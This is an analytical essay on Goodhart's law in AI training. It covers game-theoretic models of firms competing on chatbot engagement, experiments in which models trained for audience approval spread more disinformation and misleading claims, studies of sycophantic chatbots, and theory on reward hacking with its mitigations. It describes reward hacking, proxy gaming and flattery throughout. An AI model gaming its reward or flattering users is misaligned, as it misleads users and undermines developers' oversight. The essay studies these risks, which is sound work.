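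Finally, the harm has to fall on someone other than the company, because a company that paid for the damage itself would have reason to hold back. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) observes that the public usually bears the harm from deceptive product claims and disinformation, while the organisation that deployed the system may be held responsible only if a court finds it liable.

A small example shows how these conditions can trap firms. Two firms sell competing chatbots, and each can either restrain itself or optimise the proxy aggressively. The numbers are invented profits, with firm A's listed first.

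| | Firm B restrains | Firm B pushes |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A restrains | 10, 10 | 6, 12 |
| Firm A pushes | 12, 6 | 7, 7 |

If B holds back, A earns 12 by pushing and 10 by holding back. If B pushes, A earns 7 by pushing and 6 by holding back. Each firm therefore does better by pushing, whatever the other does, so both push and earn 7 each instead of the 10 each would earn if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. It doesn't require either firm to be greedy or short-sighted, and even a manager at A who understands all the payoffs can't raise A's earnings by holding back alone.

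Now suppose that a firm that pushes has to pay a penalty of 4.

| | Firm B restrains | Firm B pushes |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A restrains | 10, 10 | 6, 8 |
| Firm A pushes | 8, 6 | 3, 3 |

Restraint is now better for each firm whatever the other does, and both earn 10. The penalty could be a fine, lost customers or a damaged reputation. Any penalty above 2 is enough. With a penalty between 1 and 2, a firm does better by pushing if its rival holds back but worse if its rival is already pushing, so one firm pushes and the other holds back.

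The penalty has to be likely as well as large. If a regulator catches half of all offenders, a fine of 4 costs an offender 2 on average, which only cancels the gain. If it catches one in four, the fine has to exceed 8. A fault that customers can't easily see will often be difficult for a regulator to prove, for the same reason.

The table covers only one round, but firms compete repeatedly. Suppose each firm restrains itself as long as the other does, and pushes forever once the other has pushed. A firm that breaks this truce gains 2 straight away and loses 3 in every later round. If it values each round's profit at a fraction d of the previous round's, the truce holds when 3d/(1 − d) is at least 2, so d must be at least 0.4, which is not demanding. But if the rival takes four rounds to notice, d must be at least about 0.8, and if it takes ten, about 0.91. Competitors can easily test each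 other's chatbots for flattery, but they can't see what signals went into training them. A truce is also harder to keep among many firms than between two.

Much depends on the two 7s in the corner, which assume that when both firms push, their efforts mostly cancel out. If pushing makes people use chatbots more overall, both firms might earn 11 instead, and neither would want a truce. The only losers would then be people whose payoffs aren't in the table. A penalty of 4 would also no longer guarantee restraint, because a firm facing a rival that pushes would earn 7 after the penalty by pushing and 6 by restraining. The penalty would have to exceed 5.

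So competition makes harm inevitable only for some payoffs. A company with growth targets, as OpenAI has had, may give more weight to the payoff of 12, and advertising, reputation and regulation can all raise or lower the payoffs. The table doesn't show what the real payoffs are.

### Training models to win an audience

El and Zou tried to observe the trade-off directly. Their paper's title refers to Scott Alexander's 2014 essay on Moloch, his name for competition that leaves everyone worse off. They gave two small open models with about 8 billion parameters each, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, three tasks: writing sales pitches for electronics from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. They prompted the models to stay faithful to the source.

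Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played an audience of 20 characters. Each character read two messages, commented on them and chose one. El and Zou then trained the models in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate the message that most of the audience chose. In text feedback, it also learns to predict the audience's comments. El and Zou used GPT-4o to check the messages for five kinds of harmful behaviour. These messages covered 1,024 products, candidates or articles per job, none of which the models had seen in training.

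Both methods generally made the models more persuasive. The largest gain came from training Qwen with text feedback, after which its social media posts beat the untrained model's posts 57.5% of the time. El and Zou call this a 7.5% boost in engagement, but it is 7.5 percentage points above an even split, not 7.5% more likes. The harms were as follows, with the change relative to the untrained model in brackets.

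| Behaviour | Model | Before training | After rejection fine-tuning | After text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading sales pitches | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% (+57.1%) | 1.27% (+39.6%) |
| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% (+5.7%) | 2.60% (+14.0%) |
| Populist campaign language | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% (+12.5%) | 29.87% (+11.9%) |
| | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% (+6.2%) | 24.97% (+8.5%) |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% (+22.3%) | 7.23% (+26.8%) |
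| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% (+26.2%) | 6.41% (+26.2%) |
| Posts encouraging unsafe acts | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% (+5.6%) | 1.86% (+16.3%) |
| | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% (+26.5%) | 1.37% (+39.8%) |
| Disinformation in posts | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% (+139.2%) | 4.79% (+188.6%) |
| | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% (−14.7%) | 5.53% (−28.9%) |

The most striking figure is a 188.6% rise in disinformation, from 1.66% of posts to 4.79%, or from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. This is still a real deterioration, and it would be noticeable on a platform that carries millions of posts. But "disinformation" here means any number that does not appear in the source. In one example, the news article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the trained model wrote 80. The check would also flag a harmless figure that the model added from general knowledge.

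Two of the results don't fit the idea that a model gains an audience by behaving worse. Llama's posts became more popular under both methods, winning 52.8% and 52.4% of comparisons, but contained fewer invented numbers. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading after rejection fine-tuning but won only 50.08% of comparisons. A firm wouldn't choose a model for its sales because of so small a gain, so competition wouldn't help it spread. The rise in misleading pitches may be a side effect of fine-tuning, or partly chance, since it amounts to about five extra pitches in 1,024. El and Zou did not train a comparison model on randomly chosen messages, which would have helped to separate the effect of pleasing the audience from the effect of further training.

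The abstract's headline figures also need care because some pair a gain from one trained model with a harm from another. The abstract puts a 6.3% increase in sales beside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Llama made the 6.3-point gain with rejection fine-tuning, which raised misleading pitches by 5.7%, while the 14.0% rise came with text feedback. For elections, the abstract combines Llama's 4.9-point gain in votes with the rises in disinformation and populism from a trained Qwen model that gained only 2.4 points. The social media figures all come from one trained model. The abstract that El and Zou presented at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, repeats these numbers.

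El and Zou also repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, income, education and similar traits instead of biographies. Populist language and misleading pitches rose in all four combinations of model and training method, but disinformation in posts and encouragement of unsafe acts each fell in three of the four. Qwen's pitches did far better with this audience, winning 57.75% of comparisons after text feedback, while the share of misleading ones barely moved, from 1.17% to 1.24%. The amount of deception that accompanies a gain in persuasion evidently varies. The rise in populism is the most consistent result, perhaps because an audience can respond directly to charged language, whereas an invented number may not make a post more appealing.

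The simulation also meets the conditions the argument assumes. The characters see only the two messages, so they can't check a claim against the product description. They can freely choose the other message, and nobody penalises a false claim. El and Zou acknowledge that real people can draw on outside knowledge and punish fabrication, which might reduce the harm. Even under these conditions, the advantage from training was modest. In a market worth 20, a 57.5% share is worth 11.5 and leaves 8.5 for the rival, compared with 12 and 6 in the two-firm table. A penalty of just over 1.5 would wipe out the gain.

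### Which chatbot people go back to

The competitive argument has better evidence on the separate question of whether real users reward the proxy. In October 2026, *Computers in Human Behavior* published online an experiment by Hall and Hart. The Korean article *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026) describes it in detail. Each of the 438 participants picked a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One affirmed the person's views, one challenged them, and one was a popular model with its default settings.

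People who talked to the affirming chatbot liked it more, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more, wrote longer replies and worked through their own thinking in more depth. If return visits are the proxy and clearer thinking is the goal, optimising the proxy would favour the affirming chatbot over the one that better serves the goal. The default model had much the same effects as the affirming one.

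In a larger experiment by Cheng and co-authors, published in *Science*, more than 2,400 people used either a sycophantic or a more critical system. They also preferred the sycophantic one, trusted it more and were readier to return to it, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When AI Agrees Too Easily, It May Be Changing How We Think*. KUNC's *AI affirms our own viewpoints and harms willingness to resolve conflict* (2026) reports that the flattered users were 10% less willing to apologise, put things right or change their behaviour. Some of that harm falls on friends or partners who don't get an apology and aren't the chatbot's customers. Michigan Public's *Sycophantic AI flatters and suggests you are not to blame* (2026) quotes the researchers' conclusion that this "creates perverse incentives for sycophancy to persist".

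These experiments support the first step of the argument, that users favour the agreeable product. They are weaker evidence that users would leave a competitor for it, since people who say they would use a chatbot again may not switch to it. Hall and Hart's participants each had one conversation on one kind of topic, and Lee notes that a challenging chatbot might earn more trust over months of use. Nobody measured whether people went on to make better decisions, but those who used the challenging chatbot reported learning more, so the benefit was at least partly visible to them. Each participant used only one of the three chatbots, so nobody could weigh a pleasant conversation against an instructive one. A study that let people try both kinds for a few weeks and then choose would be closer to a real customer's situation.

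Making AI models less sycophantic seems technically easy. Lee also describes a test by De La Rosa and Madisetti, who ran 1,280 simulated conversations between eight AI models and users with delusional beliefs. No real patients took part. An instruction not to reinforce beliefs just to please the user cut the replies that affirmed a delusion by 73.8%, and adding a self-checking step raised the reduction to 77%. Lee worries that a company could easily make this change but not want to, because users may like the result less.

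Competition could explain why the default chatbot resembles the flattering one, but a monopolist could have built the same product. Raters tend to prefer answers that match their own opinions, so a developer that trains on their ratings will get a more agreeable model whether or not it has a rival. To show that competition was to blame, one would need to find a company that knew its chatbot was too agreeable and could have corrected it, but chose not to for fear of losing users.

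## The case that a flawed proxy can be optimised safely

Competition may push every company to keep raising its proxy scores, but users lose out only if higher scores eventually mean answers of lower true value. Whether that happens depends on the error, which is the difference between an answer's proxy score and its true value. Some kinds of error do no damage however hard a developer optimises.

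### Bell curves and heavy tails

In the simplest case from the first section, the proxy is the sum of the goal and an independent error, and both follow bell curves. If each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a proxy score of 4 predicts a goal value of 2, and a score of 8 predicts 4.

The goal keeps rising with the score because extreme values of a bell curve are very rare. A score of 8 is about nine million times as likely to come from 4 points of goal and 4 of error as from 8 points of error alone. High scores therefore come mostly from answers that are both good and somewhat overrated.

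In *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa compare this with a heavy-tailed error. Suppose the goal still follows a bell curve, but the chance of an error above x is 1/x³, so an error twice as large is only eight times as rare. A very high score is now most likely to come from one enormous error. Answers that score above 10 have an average goal value of about 0.3, and those that score above 30 average about 0.1. As the threshold rises further, the average falls towards 0, its value with no threshold.

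The outcome that Thomas and Kwa call catastrophic is not a net harm. They point out that if the error is independent of the goal, selecting for high scores cannot bring the average goal value below its starting point, because a better answer is at least as likely to pass the threshold as a worse one. The developer loses the improvement that milder selection would have achieved, but users are no worse off than with no selection.

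El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, analysed several combinations of goal and error. They call the Goodhart effect weak if the proxy stops being informative about the goal among the top scorers, and strong if higher proxy scores in that group go with lower goal values. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, use different labels. They call the effect benign if the goal keeps rising towards its maximum while its correlation with the proxy fades, weak if the goal stays below some level short of its maximum, and strong if the goal falls to its minimum.

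| Goal | Error | Average goal as selection gets stricter | 2024 name | 2025 name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | Independent bell curve | Keeps rising | Weak | Benign |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | Independent, each extra point equally hard to reach (exponential) | Rises, then levels off | Weak | Weak |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | Independent, heavy tail | Rises, then returns to 0.5 | Strong | Weak |
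| Heavy tail | Independent, thinner tail than the goal's | Keeps rising | None | None |
| Exponential | Heavy tail, with larger errors when the goal is low | Falls to its minimum | Strong | Strong |

The heavy-tailed error in the third row causes harm even when the proxy and the goal start out almost perfectly correlated. El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a rule of thumb for how strictly a developer can select in such cases before the effect becomes strong. With a correlation of 0.9, the developer should keep at least about half of the candidates, and with 0.99, at least 14%. Keeping only the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. Best-of-16 sampling, which is mild by the field's standards, already selects from roughly the top 6%.

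These limits depend on the shape of the goal's distribution as well as the error's. When El-Mhamdi and Hoang gave the goal a heavy tail too, though a thinner one than the error's, the goal's value began to fall only once selection was strict enough to pick about one candidate in four million.

### Errors that depend on the goal

Independence is a strong assumption, and Thomas and Kwa say it fails in real life. Ambitious plans, for example, vary more in value than modest ones and are harder to evaluate. Without independence, optimisation can cause net harm even if the evaluators are right on average and never make enormous mistakes.

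Suppose that half of a chatbot's possible answers are honest and worth 1 point to the user, and the other half are bluffs worth −1. Raters give every honest answer its correct score of 1. They catch half of the bluffs and score them −11, but they believe the rest and score them 9. The average score for a bluff is therefore −1, which matches its true value. But if the developer keeps only the top-scoring quarter of answers, all of them will be successful bluffs, and the average value to the user will drop from 0 to −1.

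*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives an example in which the goal value follows a standard normal distribution. Evaluators judge very good and very bad answers perfectly, but for answers within one standard deviation of average they make normally distributed errors with a variance of 4. As the score threshold rises, the average goal value climbs to about 0.74 and then drops to about 0.32, because overrated mediocre answers come to outnumber the excellent ones. The paper gives the eventual limit as 0. It is actually 1, because the best of the mediocre answers need the smallest errors to pass, but the average gets close to 1 only under extremely strict selection. The paper's point stands, because independent errors with such thin tails would have let the average goal value rise without limit.

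Dependence between the goal and the proxy's error is not always harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi analysed a goal and an error that jointly follow a bell curve, with variances a and b and covariance c. Under strict selection, each extra point of proxy brings (a + c)/(a + b + 2c) points of goal. They assume that the goal varies more than the error, but this gain is positive whenever a + c is positive, that is, whenever the proxy and the goal are positively correlated. In this setting, a proxy that starts out positively correlated with the goal never becomes harmful as selection gets stricter.

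In the bluffing example, the damage comes from errors that vary more for bad answers than for good ones. Majka and El-Mhamdi's last case has the same feature but, oddly, the average goal value falls faster when the error has a lighter tail. Doubling the score threshold cuts that average to a quarter for one tail weight, and to an eighth for a lighter one. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a more extreme case, in which the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of the goal, but have thicker tails the worse the outcome is. As selection gets stricter, the expected goal value falls without limit.

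The safety of optimising a flawed proxy depends largely on whether evaluators make their biggest mistakes about bad work. They may well do so when judging advice, because a persuasive wrong answer can fool a rater. They don't when checking formal proofs, because a computer can check every step, however brilliant the proof is. A developer might therefore optimise hard for verified proofs but cautiously for advice.

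Feedback between a system and its users can also create large errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated software that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever they have already seen. The proxy, which estimated the user's satisfaction, underestimated this drift. Across 100,000 versions, the proxy and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The version with the highest proxy score (61,099) had a goal value of only 986, while the highest goal value of any version was 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't consider such a simple model compelling evidence about real systems, but it does show that the version with the best proxy score can be a terrible choice even when the proxy correlates well with the goal.

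### What kind of errors do reward models make?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The models' scores for tens of thousands of random strings and chatbot replies mostly looked like a bell curve. The researchers then searched algorithmically for text that the larger model would rate extremely highly. The best text they found was so improbable that a chatbot using it for 1% of its replies would move 13.35 nats from its starting point (in KL divergence), but its average score would rise by less than 0.03.

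That is reassuring about these two models, but both are small and now old, and no search can cover every possible text. The finding also concerns only the scores, not the errors. A thumbs-up rate can't exceed 100%, so it has no heavy upper tail, but the harm from a reply that earned a thumbs-up can still be enormous. El-Mhamdi and Hoang similarly point out that if the proxy has no extreme values but the goal has very bad ones, the error has a heavy tail that comes entirely from the goal.

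When Gao and colleagues optimised language models against small reward models, performance on the true goal fell. This would not have happened if the reward models' errors had been light-tailed and independent of the goal. Kwa and colleagues think the errors were most likely not independent, because the optimised answers picked up features that the reward model overrates and people dislike. They also say that a better search might find heavy-tailed errors, or that the OpenAI reward models Gao and colleagues used might have had them.

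### Proxies that nobody can hack

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, looked for proxies that would be safe under any optimisation. They call a proxy hackable if one way of behaving scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the goal. If no such pair of behaviours exists, raising the proxy score can never lower the goal value.

One of their examples is a cleaning robot whose owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone outscores cleaning the other two rooms. Counting the bedroom too makes the proxy unhackable, even though it still ignores the kitchen, because the robot can then never raise its score by cleaning fewer rooms.

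This safety disappears if the robot can act at random. A robot that tosses a coin to decide whether to clean only the attic or nothing has a higher proxy score than one that cleans only the kitchen (0.5 against 0), but it cleans half as many rooms on average. Skalse and colleagues proved that once all randomised behaviour is allowed, every proxy is hackable unless it ranks all behaviour exactly as the goal does, or either the proxy or the goal treats all behaviour as equally good.

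The theorem concerns whether a harmful swap exists, not whether training would ever make it, though it is sometimes read as support for inevitability. Skalse and colleagues call their definition conservative and suggest studying proxies that are safe with high probability or under limited optimisation. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use a more forgiving definition. They start from a reference policy, such as the model before tuning, and require the proxy and the goal to be correlated across its behaviour. Reward hacking then occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the goal less well achieved than under the reference policy, which earlier sections called net harm. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that a proxy corrected with feedback can meet this standard.

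### Can anyone locate the breaking point?

The machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein argued in a 2022 essay for a strong version of Goodhart's law, in which optimising a measure effectively enough makes the thing it was meant to track worse, not just harder to see. He generalises from overfitting, in which a network trained for too long on a fixed set of examples starts to memorise their quirks and does worse on new ones. He expects the same pattern wherever people pursue a proxy efficiently, from schools to economies.

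This is false as a universal law, because the bell-curve case is a counterexample. Overfitting is also a less clear-cut precedent than it seems. El-Mhamdi and Hoang note that modern networks often show "double descent", in which errors on new examples fall, rise and then fall again as training continues. Sohl-Dickstein may still be right about what usually happens. The essay recommends many of the usual remedies for overfitting, such as stopping early.

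Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, also argue that harm is the plausible default and that nobody can tell in advance where it will begin. Training never fully achieves the objective developers write down, because data, computation and model size are finite. The written objective also never fully captures what developers want. Whether the resulting gap is dangerous depends on the tail of its distribution, which nobody can work out because nobody can express the goal mathematically. Maier and colleagues think a thin tail is unlikely, because the gap can grow along any of the many dimensions the proxy leaves out. They conclude that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimisation, and fear that increasingly capable systems will otherwise escape human control.

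The argument about knowledge is a strong objection to one attractive solution. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) includes a proof using a proxy that cannot be over-optimised on average. The proxy scores each response with the best estimate of its goal value given the available ratings. In the bell-curve example, this estimate is half the raw score. When the error is heavy-tailed, the proxy treats a very high raw score as a probable mistake, so optimisation does not favour responses with such scores. The average goal value then always equals the average proxy score, however hard anyone optimises. But calculating these estimates requires a correct model of how the ratings go wrong, which Maier and colleagues say developers lack.

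Maier and colleagues' conclusion is less secure. People can often judge an answer even when they can't define what makes it good, so a developer can use their judgements to check a system against a goal nobody has written down. Those checks could reveal when further optimisation starts to do harm, though they may not predict it beforehand. The limit Maier and colleagues propose also has the same difficulty as the methods it would replace. They suggest stopping early with a safety margin or restricting the size of the model, but nobody can say how large a margin is enough without some idea of where the danger begins.

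### What an audit can detect

An audit would check a sample of answers with a measure too expensive to use in training, such as an hour of review by an expert. If the proxy keeps rising between two versions while the audit score falls, the developer has optimised past the point where the answers were best and can return to an earlier version.

Suppose expert scores have a standard deviation of 1. Auditing 800 answers from each of two versions gives a margin of error of about 0.1 on the difference between their averages. That would probably reveal a drop of 0.15, but detecting a drop of 0.02 would take about 20,000 answers per version. An audit of that size is expensive but feasible for a large company, at least for an occasional release. A developer who updates a model every five hours could not do it for every update.

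Rare harms are much harder to catch. If one answer in 10,000 is disastrous, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of containing no disastrous answers. These rare cases matter most when the goal has a long tail of terrible outcomes. A developer can improve the odds of finding them by auditing the answers with the highest proxy scores, or the ones that changed most since the last version, instead of a random sample.

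An audit is also a proxy. Using it to choose the best of 20 versions applies only about 2 nats of optimisation pressure, which limits the damage its errors can do. Training the model on the audit scores would remove that limit. The audit also misses any fault that the experts don't notice.

Audits work well in simulations. Gao and colleagues used a larger reward model to see where performance on the goal peaked, and Aouad and colleagues found peaks in the same way using 128 test prompts. But in both experiments, the measure used for the audit was defined as the goal. Aouad and colleagues leave a test with human preferences to future work.

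### Stopping early

In their 2022 experiments, Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. With more data than that, the goal score peaked higher and declined less afterwards. They also tried a chatbot model five times as large and found that its goal score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. This is mildly encouraging because it suggests that a larger model doesn't automatically over-optimise sooner, though they compared only two sizes.

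Fixing a known flaw in the proxy may not remove the need to stop optimising early. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, correcting for the tendency to reward long answers changed the results but did not eliminate over-optimisation, and may have made it worse.

Aouad and colleagues asked how far a developer can go with a given amount of data. They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the goal, trained much smaller ones on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons, and recorded the highest goal score each could reach. In their theory, the achievable gain grows roughly with

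√(the smaller of K and ln M),

where K is the KL divergence in nats and M is the number of comparisons. Any KL beyond about ln M is wasted at best. The predicted curve fitted the smallest model's results very well, explaining 99.2% of the variation, though a plain logarithm of M explained 99.0%. The shape held up even when the researchers made a third of the comparisons wrong.

Increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises the theoretical maximum by only about 40%. The formula cannot yet be used in practice to decide when to stop optimising, because its full version depends on how much the ratings for one prompt reveal about answers to another, and the theory represents this with a single made-up fraction.

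*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a stopping rule that comes with a guarantee. It treats the proxy and the goal as two directions and assumes that the developer knows the largest possible angle between them, θ. Training first moves straight towards a higher proxy. Constraints then force it to turn aside, and each step raises the proxy less. Under the rule, the developer stops once the proxy gain per unit of movement falls below sin θ times its maximum, because further training could move away from the goal.

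In the earlier example of a chatbot that trades accuracy for pleasantness (x² + y² = 2, with x as the proxy and x + y as the goal), the angle between the proxy and the goal is 45°. The rule therefore stops optimisation at x = 1, where the goal peaks at 2. A cautious developer who assumes 60° would stop early, at x = 0.71, and one who assumes 30° would overshoot to x = 1.22. Both would get a goal value of 1.93.

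Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated worlds such as grids and mazes of branching paths. Without it, the goal rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases, so optimising a flawed proxy usually did not lead to a decline. That figure depends on how they generated the proxies, so it is weak evidence about chatbots. With the rule, there were no declines at all. However, stopping early gave up between 10% and 44% of the achievable reward on average, depending on the environment, because the rule protects every goal within the angle and most of them would have kept improving. They suggest estimating the angle with expert judgements, but the guarantee no longer holds if the estimate is too small.

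### KL penalties

Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward in proportion to the model's KL divergence from its starting point, so that the model drifts only when the gain in score exceeds the penalty. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, this worked like early stopping. The penalty raised the proxy score reached at a given KL divergence but not the goal score, although they warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

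Kwa and colleagues proved that the penalty can fail completely if the error has a heavy tail. In the first example, the chance of an error exceeding x is 1/x³, so an error above 1,000 occurs once in a billion answers. Suppose training makes such answers a million times more common, or one in a thousand. The average proxy score rises by about 1.5, but the KL divergence is only 0.013 nats, because 999 answers in 1,000 are unchanged. For a bell-shaped score with a standard deviation of 1, the same gain would require at least 1.1 nats. With even larger but rarer errors, a model could reach any average proxy score with almost no penalty and no improvement in the goal.

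If a proxy's errors are light-tailed and independent of the goal, a KL penalty gives good results, but relaxing the penalty improves them, so the developer hardly needs it. The penalty is most useful when errors are light-tailed but depend on the goal, though it doesn't guarantee good results in that case. Kwa and colleagues conclude that KL penalties alone cannot explain why training on human feedback has worked as well as it has.

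### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed the quantiliser in 2016. It takes the answers a trusted starting model would give and picks at random from the top-scoring fraction q, rather than always choosing the highest-scoring answer. No answer becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before, so the expected harm is at most 1/q times the starting model's, whatever the harm is and however badly the proxy misjudges it. The heavy-tailed exploit that defeats a KL penalty has to make an answer a million times more likely, which this limit prevents.

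The next table gives the cost for the example with two independent standard bell curves.

| Top fraction q | Average goal value | Most that expected harm can grow |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.24 | 10 times |
| 1% | 1.88 | 100 times |
| 0.1% | 2.38 | 1,000 times |

Each tenfold reduction in q multiplies the possible harm by ten and brings a smaller improvement than the last. Whether the trade is acceptable depends on the starting model. If that model gives a dangerous answer once in a million replies, a quantiliser with q = 1% gives one at most once in 10,000, which may be far too often for a product with a billion users. The bound also weakens when an agent quantilises each step separately. With q = 10% at each of ten steps, a harmful sequence could become up to ten billion times as likely, so the limit has to cover the whole task.

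### Preparing for the worst goal

The newest of these methods builds on the definition by Laidlaw and colleagues. They had proposed penalising a model for straying from the reference policy, with a heavier penalty when the proxy is less reliable. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, instead consider every goal that has a given correlation r with the proxy across the reference policy's behaviour, and train the model to do as well as possible on the worst of them. If the real goal is among these, it improves by at least

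r × P − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − P²).

Here P is the gain in the proxy, and χ² is the chi-squared divergence, another measure of how far the model has moved. Both P and the improvement are in standard deviations. With r = 0.8, P = 1 and χ² = 1.25, the guaranteed improvement is 0.5. If the model had to move further for the same gain, so that χ² = 5, the bound would be −0.4 and an improvement would no longer be guaranteed.

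Chi-squared (χ²) divergence rises much more than KL divergence when rare behaviour becomes common. In the heavy-tailed example, KL divergence was only 0.013 nats, but χ² is about 1,000. Training with a χ² penalty would therefore not push a model towards those scores.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and watering tomatoes, and on a small language-model task. It did better than the method of Laidlaw and colleagues on the worst-case goal and remained competitive on the real one, so in these tests the added caution did little to reduce performance on the real goal. But the method is trained for the worst case, so the worst-case comparison favours it. The worst-case scores also exclude any runs in which a model did something the reference policy never does.

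The researchers had no principled way to choose r, so they tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The chosen value ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin. For a real product, an audit might give a better estimate. Because r describes the reference policy, experts could score a sample of that policy's answers before any optimisation begins. With 1,000 answers and a correlation near 0.8, the estimate would usually be within about 0.02 of the true value, provided that the scores have no heavy tails. But the sample would not cover behaviour that the reference policy never produces, and the worst-case goal can be arbitrarily bad for that behaviour.

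## The case that deployed systems are under little pressure

Limiting optimisation is worthwhile only if deployed systems are under strong pressure to optimise narrow proxies, and sceptics doubt that they are. Most chatbots run on fixed weights, the numbers set in training that determine how a model responds. Users' thumbs-down clicks don't change those weights between releases. When developers replace a model, they usually choose from a handful of versions using a few noisy comparisons. On this view, users' reactions have too little influence on a deployed model to push it far towards any proxy.

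### How much information a release decision carries

A forum post includes an estimate of how much pressure A/B testing can exert. Its author worries that such tests will favour versions that keep users coming back over versions that help them, since return visits are easier to measure and closer to revenue. But the author also points out that each decision to accept or reject a change carries at most one bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question. The author counted 92 changes to Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, in October 2025. Even if Anthropic had A/B tested all of them, users' reactions would have contributed at most 92 bits that month. The author thought such testing had probably not shaped models much so far.

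The true figure would be lower. A decision carries a full bit only if acceptance and rejection are equally likely beforehand. If a developer accepts nine changes in ten, each decision carries about 0.47 bits, and all 92 carry about 43. Noise reduces the information further. If a test identifies the higher-scoring version only three times in four, its result provides about 0.19 bits of information on which version scores higher, so 92 tests provide about 17 bits.

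Noise shrinks as a product grows, however. If about half of all users return the next day, the margin of error on the difference in return rates between two versions is about 1.4 percentage points with 10,000 users on each, and about 0.14 with a million on each. A company with a large user base can therefore select for effects that a smaller one would miss.

Other ways of using feedback can supply far more information:

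| Method | What the feedback selects | Most information it can supply |
|---|---|---|
| One A/B test | One of two versions | 1 bit |
| 92 A/B tests | Which of 92 changes to keep | 92 bits |
| Best-of-16 sampling | One of 16 answers to a single prompt | 4 bits per reply |
| Reinforcement learning on a million thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings | Which kinds of answer become more likely | 1,000,000 bits |

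In best-of-16 sampling, a reward model picks the best of 16 candidate replies, and nothing carries over to the next reply. In reinforcement learning, changes accumulate in the weights. Reinforcement learning also links each rating to a particular answer, whereas an A/B test produces one overall result for a whole version and doesn't show which of its differences users liked. Cursor's continually retrained Composer belongs in the last row of the table.

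### What a count of bits leaves out

A choice that carries little information can still change behaviour a lot. One bit can decide between two versions that behave differently in every conversation, as it did when OpenAI released its sycophantic update to GPT-4o. Counting bits also leaves out everything the developer did to produce the versions. If both came from long training against a reward model, that training already applied much more pressure than the A/B test adds.

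Ninety-two bits is also not necessarily a small amount. Suppose each of the 92 changes raises or lowers return visits by a random amount that follows a bell curve centred on zero, and the developer keeps only the changes that raise them. The total gain will average about 37 times the standard deviation of a single change. A developer who kept all 92 without testing would have about one chance in 16,000 of doing as well. But the gain depends on the size of the changes, which the bits don't measure. If a typical change moves the return rate by a hundredth of a percentage point, the total gain is under half a point.

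The effect of a change in behaviour also depends on its direction. Wahi gives an example with three equally likely answers of equal quality, where the evaluator overrates only the second, by one point. Raising the probability of the first answer to 70% shifts behaviour by 0.28 nats and cuts the average overrating from 0.33 to 0.15. Raising the probability of the second to 40% shifts behaviour by only 0.013 nats but increases the average overrating to 0.40.

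Wahi also states a bound that could help the sceptic. If the proxy's error falls within a range of width M, a shift of d nats can change the average error by at most M√(d/2). When the proxy and the goal both run from 0 to 1, M is at most 2, so a shift of 0.02 nats can add at most 0.2 to the average error. But a developer would have to estimate d from the model's replies, and couldn't get it from the number of release decisions or the length of an edit.

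### Does training produce a model that seeks reward?

Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reinforcement learning need not produce a system that seeks reward. Reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. If a robot earns reward for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens habits such as grabbing rubbish when it sees some. The robot may never represent the reward, and if it later learned that pressing a button delivers reward, its training would give it no reason to press the button.

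Turner argues that although training selects models that earn a lot of reward, it need not produce models that pursue reward, just as evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing creatures that pursue it. Selecting for reward also selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies it, such as reaching red objects when the rewarded target is the only red object in the training environment. In 2023, Turner added a note restricting the argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust behaviour directly from rewards without learning to predict the environment.

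This matters for the inevitability claim because a model that acts only on learned habits stops adapting to the proxy when training stops, whereas a model that sought high scores would keep looking for new ways to get them, even with fixed weights.

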